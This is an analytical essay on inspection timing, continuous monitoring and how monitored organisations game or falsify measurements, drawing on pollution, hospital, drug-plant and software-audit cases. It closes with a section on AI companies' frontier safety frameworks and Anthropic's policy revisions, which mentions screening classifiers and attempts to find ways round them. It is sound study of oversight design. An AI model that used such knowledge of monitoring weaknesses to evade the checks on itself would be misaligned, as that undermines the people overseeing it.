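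A strict inspection can also be followed by a serious shortage. In early 2023 the United States ran short of the cancer drugs cisplatin and carboplatin after an inspection found quality problems at one company's plant. The company shut down production, according to the FDA, and other manufacturers could not meet the extra demand for carboplatin as doctors switched to it. A study that counts shortages gives this one the same weight as a brief shortage of a drug with many substitutes. The average result is a good reason for investigators to report what they find, but when one plant makes much of the supply, the regulator also needs a plan for replacing the plant's output during repairs.

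## Announced, periodic and random inspections

A firm that knows when an inspector will arrive can save its best behaviour for that day. A surprise visit stops the firm from preparing, but people may still behave better once the inspector arrives. Two large studies measured how much conditions change around an inspection, one where everyone could look up the dates in advance and one where the visits came without warning.

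### Air pollution on unmonitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses air monitors to decide whether each county meets national limits on particle pollution. Many monitors collect particles on a filter that someone has to fit, remove and send to a laboratory. In the early 1990s the EPA estimated that a site cost about $41,000 a year if it ran every day and $21,000 if it ran every sixth day. The agency lets many sites use the six-day schedule and publishes the sampling dates before the year begins.

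Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare air pollution on days when monitors were on and off. Near 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013, the air was 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, about the same as the gap between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was level across the unmonitored days and dipped on the day the monitor ran.

The six-day cycle rules out most other explanations, because nothing else obvious repeats every six days. Traffic and factory shifts follow the week, weather follows the seasons, and the monitored day falls equally often on each day of the week. Zou found no gap around sites that ran every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the same six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. Around 490 sites that closed, a gap of about 2.1% disappeared after the closure. Pollution rose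 on the days that would have been monitored and changed little on the others, so people had probably been reducing pollution on monitored days rather than moving it to other days.

The gap was largest where the readings mattered most. It exceeded 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and vanished when levels were far below the limit. Suppose a monitor shows an average of exactly 15, but the five days between readings are 7% dirtier. The true average is then

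15 × (1 + 5/6 × 0.07) ≈ 15.9

so the county breaks the limit while appearing to meet it. The real distortion may differ, because the satellite measures the whole column of air at about 10:30 in the morning, while a monitor samples air at ground level for 24 hours.

It is less clear who was responsible. The EPA penalises counties, and local governments see the monitor readings while factories usually don't. Zou found that local governments were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue a pollution warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy. But this affected only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, far too few to explain the whole gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many makers of wood products. Their plants run at about 60% of capacity and can easily postpone work, though Zou did not observe any factory doing so.

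More frequent monitoring seems to help. At sites that ran every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and not statistically significant, though Zou still detected gaming at the sites far from a monitor that ran every day. Operators can also avoid a bad reading by not running the monitor. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (2021), Mu, Rubin and Zou tested more than 1,300 monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors whose shutdowns looked strategic.

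### Hospital deaths during survey weeks

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months. Each inspection lasts about a week. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. They compared patients admitted during an inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before or after it.

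Of the patients admitted in survey weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one death for every 830 admissions. That would mean roughly 290 fewer deaths among the 245,000 patients admitted during surveys. The true gap could plausibly be from 0.01 to 0.22 points. At major teaching hospitals, the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93% during surveys.

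AcademyHealth, an organisation for health researchers, points out that the comparison resembles a randomised trial because hospitals can't choose the week of a survey. The number of admissions, the patients' characteristics and the procedures they had were all similar while the surveyors were there, which suggests that hospitals weren't turning away difficult cases. To test whether the drop was due to chance, the researchers generated 1,000 random sets of survey dates. The real drop was larger than 99.5% of the changes they found with those dates.

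Nobody knows what the staff did differently. Infection rates and the study's other safety measures did not change significantly, although surveyors watch such things closely. Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, an article from Harvard Medical School, reports that the researchers suspect clinicians were more alert because someone was watching. The study is therefore good evidence that care improves under observation, but weaker evidence that hospitals neglect particular required procedures the rest of the time.

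The benefit faded soon after the surveyors left. Hospitals know roughly when a survey is due, and many train their staff to be ready, so care may already have improved in the weeks before. If so, comparing those weeks with the survey itself would understate the benefit.

### Why a known date concentrates effort

In the simplest theory, a firm complies when the expected penalty for a lapse is greater than the saving. Suppose the valve factory saves $100 a day by shortening its pressure tests, and would lose $50,000 if an auditor caught it. The auditor comes on one of 250 working days a year. If the factory knows which day, it can do full tests then and shorten them on the other 249, saving $24,900 with no risk of being caught.

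Now suppose the auditor has a 1-in-250 chance of coming on any given day, no matter when the last visit was. The expected loss from shortening the tests is $200 a day, so the factory does them in full all year. This works only if the chance stays the same after a visit. If the auditor instead picked one random day in each calendar year, a factory audited in March would know that no audit was coming until January.

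Random audits don't help if the threat of a penalty is too weak. If shorter tests saved $300 a day, the factory would shorten them every day under random audits, whereas it would run full tests for at least one day if it knew the audit date. The economist Edward Lazear similarly concluded that monitoring should be predictable when it is very costly and random otherwise.

Most firms can't switch their safety practices on and off in a day, so they have to start preparing earlier. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model a firm whose quality is either high or low and changes at random moments. Effort makes high quality more likely. Customers can't see quality, so the firm's income depends on its reputation, and an inspection reveals the truth. Effort today therefore pays off only if its effect lasts until the next inspection. The firm always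 makes full effort if, at every moment, the average value of

e^(−(r + λ) × time until the next inspection)

is at least q. Here r is the interest rate, λ is how quickly the effect of effort wears off, and q is the cost of effort as a share of what it would gain if the inspector came immediately.

To see how this works, ignore interest, set λ at 1 per year and let effort cost half of what it could gain, so that q = 0.5. With a known audit date once a year, the firm's calculation looks like this:

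| Months until the audit | Share of the benefit that remains | Is effort worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 37% | No |
| 9 | 47% | No |
| 6 | 61% | Yes |
| 3 | 78% | Yes |
| 1 | 92% | Yes |

The firm makes no effort for the first 3.7 months after each audit and full effort for the remaining 8.3. If audits came at random, equally likely on any day and averaging one a year, the share would be 50% every day, which is just enough to keep the firm working all year. Fixed audits would have to come every 8.3 months to have the same effect, which would require 44% more audits.

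Some practices lapse much faster. If the effect of effort wears off twelve times as quickly, the firm starts preparing only three weeks before a known date, and random visits have to average one a month to sustain its effort. An annual surprise audit might therefore persuade a company to maintain its machines, but not to make sure operators disinfect their gloves every fifteen minutes.

### When fixed dates are better

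Random inspections can be a poor way to gather information, because an inspector who happens to return a week after the last visit will learn almost nothing new. Varas and colleagues find that purely random inspections are best when the regulator only wants to motivate the firm, and that fixed dates are best when the regulator mainly wants information about the firm and the firm has good reasons of its own to maintain quality. Teachers similarly use surprise quizzes to keep students working and scheduled exams to find out what they have learned.

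A regulator that wants both should usually combine the two methods. After each visit, a firm gets a "holiday" from inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator immediately inspects some of the firms and puts the rest in a pool, where each has the same chance of a visit every day. In the example above, the regulator would inspect 28% of the firms at the end of a three-month holiday, and the others would then face random visits at an average rate of one a year. The firms would keep working during the holiday because they might be inspected as soon as it ended.

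The model assumes that an inspection always reveals the truth and that the regulator sticks to its plan, and it leaves out fines. Different assumptions can change the result. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models firms that can report their own lapses. The regulator then gets the most compliance by inspecting at fixed intervals and suspending inspections while a firm is reporting a problem. Surprise may therefore matter less where firms have good reasons to report themselves.

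### Surprise visits to foreign drug plants

American drug plants usually get no warning of an FDA inspection, but foreign plants have often had weeks of notice. Sweeney (2025), an FDA official, gives practical reasons for this notice in the presentation *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*. Investigators need visas, travel arrangements and site access, and notice helps ensure that the right records and staff are available.

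When the FDA gives a few weeks' notice of an inspection, a plant can put off cleaning its floors or tidying its records until the notice arrives, even if it couldn't have predicted the date. It can't replace old equipment or retrain its whole staff in that time. Similarly, warning the restaurants in Las Vegas mainly reduced the violations that staff could fix quickly. Notice also gives a dishonest plant time to falsify records.

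In December 2013, the FDA approved a pilot of short-notice and unannounced inspections in India, according to an account by the journalist Katherine Eban quoted by the blogger Chemjobber (2019). The next month, two investigators planned a surprise visit to a plant in northern India on a Monday, but went on the Sunday instead because they feared that managers had heard they were coming.

US inspections of foreign drug plants were still generally announced in advance when the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed them. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022) questioned whether they were equivalent to domestic inspections, partly because of the notice and partly because investigators might rely on the plant's own staff to translate. In March 2021, 73% of the establishments making active ingredients for the US market and 52% of those making finished drugs were overseas.

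The FDA was planning new pilots of unannounced inspections and independent translation, but the pandemic had delayed them and their designs were unfinished. GAO recommended that the FDA specify in advance what information it would need to judge whether the pilots worked. Otherwise the agency might complete many unannounced inspections without learning how much difference the lack of notice made.

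The FDA's pilot of unannounced inspections began in India in March 2022 and also covers China. The FDA gave GAO an evaluation of the first phase dated April 2023, and in October 2023 it supplied a plan that satisfied GAO's recommendation. In its account, GAO describes the plan's objectives and methods as sound but gives no results. The translation pilot had not started by July 2025. The FDA said it lacked the resources to start it.

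In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections to more foreign makers of food, drugs and other medical products. It also said it would clarify its rules so that investigators refuse hotels and transport from the companies they inspect. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, called the existing system a "double standard". The agency said it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign firms had advance notice of inspections.

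That comparison can't show the effect of advance notice, because foreign and American plants differ in many other ways. They make different products under different local regulators, and the FDA may choose foreign sites partly because it already suspects a problem. Advance notice should make foreign plants look better, so it can't explain why they look worse.

Suppose investigators find serious deficiencies in 10% of American inspections and 20% of foreign ones. If notice makes no difference, foreign plants are twice as likely to have such deficiencies. If notice allows half of the deficient foreign plants to fix or hide their problems in time, 40% had serious deficiencies before the warning, and foreign plants are four times as likely to have them. The FDA's figures fit both possibilities equally well. The agency could test which is right by choosing at random which of a group of similar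 foreign plants to warn. Comparing its announced and unannounced foreign visits wouldn't be enough if it reserved unannounced visits for the plants it trusted least.

The FDA carried out more unannounced drug inspections in China and India in the 2026 fiscal year than in the year before, according to *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The increase shows that the FDA is using the policy, but not that unannounced inspections find more problems or improve the plants.

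Surprise also can't make up for too few visits, because plant managers who doubt that inspectors will come have little reason to fear an unannounced inspection. Waldman and Roberts (2025), in *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts*, found that inspections of foreign food plants had dropped to their lowest level since 2011, apart from the pandemic. Current and former FDA officials blamed deep staffing cuts. The FDA also still can't inspect every drug plant every two years. Sweeney told a conference that this made the timing less predictable, but "at some point, we will come", according to RAPS.

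### One-day inspections

The FDA is also testing shorter visits, which could let it reach more plants. In April 2026 it began a pilot of one-day assessments at lower-risk sites, including makers of food and medical products. The FDA (2026) reported that it had done about 46 by late April, and that most found nothing that called for action. Investigators can stay longer if they find a significant problem, and some did. When it announced these early results, the agency planned to continue the pilot until the end of the fiscal year in September and was still developing measures of its success.

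In their analysis *One Day at a Time*, the lawyers Richardson and Snow (2026) write that the FDA uses AI to pick the sites but has not published which tools or data it relies on. They add that investigators don't have to say on arrival that they plan to stay for only a day. This should help with deterrence, because a plant that knew the investigators were leaving that evening could stall them.

Short visits can deter violations more than long ones if investigators don't miss too much in the shorter time. Suppose the FDA can make five one-day visits for the price of one five-day inspection. A plant is then five times as likely to get a visit, so the expected penalty for a violation rises as long as a one-day visit has more than a fifth of the long inspection's chance of catching it. One-day visits would probably meet that threshold for a dirty production line, but they might not for falsified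 laboratory records. Travel costs also weaken the case for short visits abroad, unless investigators can fit several into one trip.

Drug plants are particularly hard to inspect. *FDA's One-Day Inspection Pilot* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that drug inspections can take weeks and involve thousands of pages of records. A full inspection covers at least four of a plant's six systems, which include production, packaging and laboratory controls, and even an abbreviated one covers at least two.

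The clean results so far may mean that the sites were safe or that a day was too short to find their problems. If 10% of the 46 sites had a serious problem, investigators who caught 80% of such problems would find about four, and those who caught 40% would find about two. That difference is too small to show whether the FDA's inspections catch most serious problems or miss most of them. The agency could find out by sending a second team to do full inspections at a random sample of the sites that passed.

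## Continuous monitoring

Even a long inspection covers only a few days of the year. Continuous monitoring measures practice or outcomes constantly or at very short intervals. The valve factory could start tomorrow just by having someone read the log its test bench already keeps of how long each valve is under pressure.

A monitoring system can track actions, controls or outcomes. At the factory, the actions are the pressure tests. A control is a safeguard, such as a lock that stops workers from ending a test early, and a monitor can check whether anyone has switched the lock off. The outcomes are valves that leak or burst in customers' boilers. Outcomes matter most, but these failures are rare, and detecting one comes too late to help the boiler's owner. Records of actions and controls give an earlier warning if those actions and controls prevent accidents.

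It also matters who sees the data and who has to act on them. If the log goes only to a supervisor with a production quota, the short tests may continue for years. A lapse lasts until someone detects it, and then until someone repairs it. If lapses start at random times,

average length of a lapse = half the time between checks + time taken to repair it

With yearly checks and a month for repairs, the average lapse lasts seven months. Daily checks cut that to about one month. Checking every minute would save only another half day, so after that the factory can improve only by repairing faster.

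### Constant readings, occasional penalties

Researchers had tested new rules for pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state regulator there also made hundreds of plants in the city of Surat, mostly textile factories, install monitors in their chimneys. These measured pollution around the clock and sent the readings to the regulator in real time, but the regulator could punish a plant only after a visit.

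The regulator could not penalise a plant on the basis of these readings. CEEW, an Indian think tank, notes that official guidelines and a 2017 Supreme Court ruling required monitors in various polluting industries, but that nobody changed the law to make the data admissible. So the regulator used the readings to decide which plants to contact, as Greenstone, Pande and colleagues describe in *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (2020):

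| Weeks in a row among the five worst plants | Response |
|---|---|
| 1 | Text message and email |
| 2 | Email and letter |
| 3 | Meeting |
| 4 | Site visit and manual pollution sample |
| If the sample fails | Legal notice, which can lead to closure |

A plant could therefore pollute heavily for a month before anyone took a sample that could lead to a legal notice. *Monitoring Industrial Pollution in India* (Sudarshan, 2023) shows readings from one plant whose emissions during a manual test were very different from those before and after it. Such a plant could pass the test and escape the notice, even though the regulator had a month of readings showing its normal emissions. A plant could also restart the count by ranking sixth worst for a week.

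The researchers randomly assigned 280 plants to start sending readings early or late. Average particle pollution fell from about 338 to 185 milligrams per cubic metre over the project, but it fell in both groups. At the end, the early group's pollution was 19 milligrams per cubic metre lower than the late group's, with a margin of error of about 56 either way. The trial therefore found no clear effect, but it could have missed a fairly large one. Plants in the late group were also installing monitors, which may have changed their behaviour. The regulator didn't make its first site visits under the scheme until September 2018, at most a few months before the trial ended.

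The regulator later began fining plants based on the same kind of reading. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes an emissions market that began in Surat in 2019. Of 318 plants, 162 were randomly assigned to the market and the rest stayed under the old rules, but all 318 had to have monitors. Plants in the market needed permits for the total mass of particles they emitted in each period of four to six weeks. Plants without enough permits paid a fine based on the size of the shortfall, and the regulator fined a couple of plants early on to show that it would enforce the rules.

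Plants in the market emitted 20 to 30% less than the others and held enough permits 99% of the time. Both groups had monitors, so the gap came from how the regulator used the readings. Some of the gap came from the regulator lowering the overall cap during the first few periods. The regulator still settled accounts only once a period, but each plant needed permits for everything it had emitted in that period, so one clean day made little difference.

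### Hand hygiene under electronic monitoring

Hospital managers can act on monitoring data without waiting for a court to accept them. Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, studied 71 hospital units where electronic badges recorded each time a caregiver used a hand-sanitiser dispenser. The data cover more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals, about 20 million occasions for cleaning hands, and up to three and a half years.

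In the 17 days before monitoring began, caregivers used the dispensers an average of 28.4 times per bed per day, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*. At launch this jumped to 46. Use kept rising until the 20th month, then slowly declined, and after three years was back to its first-month level. The units started at different times, so a national campaign is unlikely to explain the jump, and staff without badges showed no change.

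Monitoring seemed to slow decay but did not stop it. The researchers calculated that use would take ten years to fall back to its level before the badges, but that estimate extrapolates far beyond a short trend. Units joined at different times over three years, so only the earliest could have contributed third-year data, and they may have differed from the rest.

Some units later stopped monitoring individuals but kept counting how often people used the dispensers. Use then fell below its level before the badges were introduced. UCLA Anderson Review reports a drop from 35 to 28.4, but it also gives 28.4 as the starting figure for the whole study, so one of the two may be a mistake. The paper itself also reports a drop. The researchers suggest that three years of monitoring had "crowded out" caregivers' own motivation, and that nothing replaced it when the badges were removed.

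Another possible explanation is that managers dropped the badges because they had already lost interest in hand hygiene. Only nine units stopped using them, according to an earlier conference abstract by Staats and colleagues (2015), and those units were not a random sample. If crowding out is real, though, a hospital that introduced badges to prepare for an accreditation survey and dropped them afterwards could end up with worse hand hygiene than if it had never used them.

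Monitoring helped more in units that started with better hand hygiene, so the units whose patients most needed it gained least. The data came from the company that runs the monitoring system, and they measure dispenser use, not patient infections.

### Falsified readings in China

A power plant that faces a fine has more reason to fake its readings than a nurse has to fake a dispenser record. In July 2014 China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide from coal power plants. The plants already had to publish hourly readings from their chimneys online. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, checked those readings against satellite data, which the plants could not alter. A satellite can't separate one chimney's emissions from its neighbours', so they limited this comparison to 35 plants that each accounted for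 at least half of the coal-power capacity within 35 kilometres.

| Regions | Limit before and after (mg per cubic metre) | Chimney readings | Satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less polluted | 400, then 200 | Fell 28% | Fell 19% |
| Heavily polluted "key" regions | 400, then 50 | Fell 40% | No change |

(The paper measures changes in log points and so describes the 40% fall as 51%.)

In the less polluted regions the two sources broadly agree, and among the most isolated plants they match almost exactly. So the satellite could evidently detect a real fall, and it found none where the limits were toughest. Plants in the key regions also tended to report much better compliance after a few weeks of missing data. Karplus and colleagues think that managers may have falsified readings or left out bad ones. They also note that the penalty for falsifying data had historically been lower than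 the penalty for breaking the limit. Where that is so, a plant can pay less by falsifying its data than by reporting a violation, even if it is sure to be caught.

But the evidence of falsification is indirect. Plants may have moved production to boilers that had no monitor, in which case the readings would be accurate but would understate the plants' total emissions. The key-region estimate also rests on the equivalent of about six plants followed for 33 months. The fall in their chimney readings could plausibly have been anywhere from 4% to 62%, so it is just possible that the two sources agree. Plants in the key regions also reported breaking the new limit about half the time, which one would not expect if they were all cheating.

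The evidence is stronger for city air monitors. Local officials used to collect the readings and pass them to the central government, which judged the officials partly by the results. The officials could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number. From 2012 to 2014, the central government automated the stations so that readings went to Beijing in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reports from 654 stations just before and after the switch.

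After automation, reported levels of PM10, a measure of particle pollution, immediately rose by 35% of the new average level, and the increase lasted. In the working-paper version, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019) rule out the obvious innocent explanations, because satellite readings did not jump and the equipment for measuring PM10 stayed the same. The old reports had therefore been leaving out roughly a third of the pollution. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. PM10 determined a city's official pollution score more than 90% of the time, so officials seem to have falsified mainly the reading that usually set the score.

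Automation removed one way of cheating, but local officials found others. In Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, according to *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026). In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms and paid them itself, much as a central fund had paid the auditors in Gujarat. City governments then began giving other contracts to the firm that ran their monitors. The chance that a city had done so rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After such a contract, reported pollution fell but satellite readings did not. Fisman and colleagues estimate that this collusion undid at least 65%, and possibly all, of the reform's benefit in those cities. The pattern did not appear where city leaders were too old for promotion. So central payment protects a monitor's independence only if the people it watches can't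 pay it by other means.

Accurate readings are also of little use unless someone wants to act on them. Axbard and Deng found in *Informed Enforcement* that real-time air monitors in China led officials to take more action against polluters, choose their targets better and reduce pollution. These effects came from officials whose performance was at stake, and they were stronger where the data were hard to manipulate. Among Chinese firms whose emissions data were online, 33% still broke the limits in 2019, according to a policy brief from The 2035 Initiative.

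*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) tested whether complaints reduce firms' pollution violations. Regulators had the same emissions data in every case, but volunteers' public complaints on social media cut a firm's violations by over 60%, while private complaints cut them by 25%. Regulators were 65% more likely to inspect the plant if the researchers added "likes" and "shares" to a public complaint, according to VoxChina's *Social Media Engagement Increases Government Action, Decreases Pollution*.

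### Automated checks on software

Software is easier to monitor than chimney emissions because a program can read most of its settings directly. Suppose a company's rules require it to encrypt every store of customer files. Once an hour, a program lists the stores, reads each one's encryption setting, records a pass or a fail, and alerts an engineer to any failure. Some systems also switch the encryption back on. A program can also check whether the company closed the accounts of every departing employee, whereas an auditor checks only a sample.

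The US government is rebuilding an approval system around such checks. Its Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies the security of cloud services that federal agencies use. Under the older route, Rev5, companies describe their controls in long written documents. In 2025 FedRAMP began testing a replacement called 20x. In *20x Key Security Indicators* (2025), FedRAMP argued that automated checks could continuously do most of the assessment of simple cloud services if companies no longer had to write an account of each control.

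FedRAMP formally adopted 20x on 24 June 2026 in its Consolidated Rules for 2026, according to *A Guide for Certified Cloud Service Providers CSPs Rev5 to FedRAMP 20x* (2026) by the advisory firm Aprio. Rev5 also remains in use. Companies using the new route must show that they achieve a set of specific security outcomes, the Key Security Indicators, and keep checking that they still do. FedRAMP calls this persistent validation, and its *Persistent Validation and Assessment* says one aim is to prevent "unintended drift", or decay. Someone must also regularly assess whether a company's checks are effective and complete.

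People still review the results only periodically. Schellman, which carries out these assessments, describes the new monitoring as quarterly check-ins backed by persistent evidence. Quarterly is more frequent than annual, but if a company ignores a failed check in January, its government customers might not ask about it until March.

FedRAMP doesn't assume that a machine can check everything. For each indicator, companies must list the automated checks, the other checks and how often they do each, according to FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators*. One indicator in the 2026 version of the indicators calls for automated testing of changes to the software. Another calls for persistent review of whether the company's procedures for making changes are effective, which a program can't settle alone. Most safeguards have a part that a machine can check and a part that needs judgement, as these examples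 illustrate:

| Safeguard | A program can check | A person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access | Who has administrator rights | Whether each of them needs those rights |
| Safe changes | Whether every change passed its tests | Whether the tests cover the dangerous cases |
| Incident response | Whether staff completed the yearly exercise | Whether they could handle a real attack |

There is no good evidence yet on whether 20x prevents breaches. The first services in its second pilot phase received authorisations on 6 March 2026, and six more providers had followed by 27 April, according to FedRAMP (2026). The first group had room for three participants, so the total by then was nine at most. If each of the nine had a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year, there would be a 63% chance that none of them had one. If 20x halved the risk, that chance would rise to 80%, so no serious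 breaches is the most likely result in both cases.

Researchers could compare many more companies on the two routes once 20x has grown, but companies that choose 20x may already have better automation. A more practical test would measure how long known weaknesses stay open at a company before and after it switches to 20x.

### How monitoring fails

People may start to pursue the measure and neglect the goal, a tendency often called Goodhart's law. Chinese officials also sprayed water near air monitors, which improves the reading without protecting anyone's lungs. In the cities that gave contracts to their monitoring firms, officials took fewer actions against polluters within 15 kilometres of a station. A software company could similarly raise its pass rate by removing troublesome systems from the list its program checks.

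The most useful remedy has been a second measurement that the monitored organisation doesn't control, such as the satellite data used in China. In Surat, a plant could bias every later reading by miscalibrating its monitor at the start, so the project separated the people who collected calibration samples from the laboratory that tested them. It also used encryption, spot checks and statistical tests for suspicious data, such as readings that never varied.

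A second danger is that people stop responding to alerts. Suppose a company runs 5,000 checks once an hour, and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm every time it runs. Engineers would get 120 false alarms a day. If there is also one real lapse a day, fewer than 1% of the alerts are worth reading, and a sensible engineer will soon stop reading them. The company could wait for a check to fail three times in a row before sending an alert. That would remove nearly all false alarms caused by random glitches, but it would delay real alerts by two hours and do nothing about a badly written check that fails every time. Surat's regulator kept its work manageable by contacting only the five worst plants each week, which meant it didn't contact the sixth-worst plant, however much that plant polluted.

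People may also give less attention to practices that nobody measures. The hospital dispensers were typically near the door, so a nurse who cleaned her hands on entering but forgot to clean them again at the bedside would have scored well. The possible shift to unmonitored boilers in China is a similar problem. The evidence is weaker than for falsified readings, because researchers rarely have data on what isn't monitored. Occasional inspections of unmonitored practices would help fill this gap, which is a reason to keep inspectors even where monitoring works.

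Monitors need maintenance, which people can neglect like any other safety practice. Many plants in Surat bought the cheapest device that met the rule, and some of these broke down within months. Sudarshan tracked the share of time that monitors at 66 plants were sending data. That share rose markedly after the regulator began responding to missing data in early 2018, and again when the emissions market made the readings worth money.

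## What AI companies did with their safety thresholds

AI companies have mostly written their own safety standards, in documents called frontier safety frameworks, whereas factories and airlines usually have to meet standards that someone else wrote or approved. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund that the research organisation GovAI published.

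A framework sets safety thresholds, such as a model's ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. It pairs each threshold with safeguards and states who decides whether a model has reached it and whether the safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. If a model reaches "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity, OpenAI won't release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

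Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision to the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Their decision needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors, only if the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers already pose.

The company therefore writes the standard, tests the model and judges the result. Alaska Airlines needed the FAA to accept its longer maintenance intervals, but Anthropic can change its standard with only its own board's approval, after consulting the Trust.

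### Anthropic's policy before 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time.

After a year, the company reviewed how well it had followed the policy. Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls, all of which it considered to pose minimal risk:

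| Shortfall | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The latest tests of dangerous capabilities finished three days after the three-month deadline | Extended the deadline to six months |
| Staff changed the tests of autonomy without updating the policy | Clarified the policy |
| Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities | Began tracking these gaps |
| Tests in one area were not designed to show the required sixfold safety margin | Replaced the margin with a more general requirement |

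Three of the four remedies changed the policy, and only one changed what staff did. Much of the work that had broken the old rules would have complied with the new ones. An auditor would have counted fewer violations even if the tests had stayed the same.

The longer interval is a small case of approved loosening, though it may also have been an improvement. Anthropic said the three-month deadline had made teams test often instead of thoroughly. If a rushed test had a 50% chance of spotting a dangerous ability and a careful one had an 80% chance, two rushed tests in six months would catch 75% of such abilities. That is slightly fewer than one careful test would catch, but most would be caught three months earlier. Anthropic did not publish figures showing which schedule was better.

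It did keep a second trigger, which called for new tests after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods). This trigger works like a limit on flight hours between aircraft maintenance checks, and it makes the change safer than Alaska Airlines' decision to count only months.

The next loosening came just before a compliance milestone, when a revision that took effect on 14 May 2025 narrowed the range of threats Anthropic's security standard covered. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated employees working for a hostile state, but now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. The milestone came later that month, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. These include programs that screen conversations for help with chemical and biological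 weapons, controls on who can get exemptions, rewards for people who find ways round the screening, and tighter security.

Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the screening than from an employee stealing the model. This is a reasonable view of which failure the safeguard is meant to prevent. But the company changed the standard shortly before declaring that it complied, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have met the earlier version.

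### The promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its entire Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. The previous version opened by describing the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025)). Version 3.0 dropped this language.

The old promise had an exception. Williams and Freund point out that from the second version onwards, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, the same threshold without equivalent ones. The first version had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency". The difference between the old and new policies therefore depends on what competitors are doing:

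| Situation | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Delay as needed, but only while the lead lasts |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Delay until its safeguards match theirs |
| Some close competitors lack strong safeguards | Pause, or use the exception | No commitment to delay |

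The new commitments in the first two rows also apply only to models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Outside these situations, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing. The third row describes a close race with careless rivals, which is where the race model predicts safety will suffer most.

Lack of information now also counts against a pause. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to pause unless it could show that a rival was being careless. Now it has to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is far ahead or strong evidence that its competitors are all being careful. Suppose it has five close competitors, all with strong safeguards, and an independent 80% chance of confirming this for each one. The chance of confirming it for all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

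Version 3.0 also moved some stronger safeguards from Anthropic's own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. The company wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One of these safeguards is RAND Security Level 4, which is security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model.

None of this lowered Anthropic's existing safeguards, and the company still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It is as if the valve factory kept testing every valve for sixty seconds but withdrew its promise to test for ninety if customers started buying hotter boilers. The testing stays the same at first, but protection falls relative to the danger if the boilers do get hotter.

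Anthropic also added duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its public models and its riskier internal ones, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must publish a roadmap of safety goals, though it describes these as "not hard commitments". If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic must make a serious effort to match it.

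Revisions since then have both tightened and loosened the policy. In April the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic committed to disclosing when it removes material from the public version. But it also narrowed its promise to share the complete reports, from all regular staff to at least 200 employees. It said this was because some of the material is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company.

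### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

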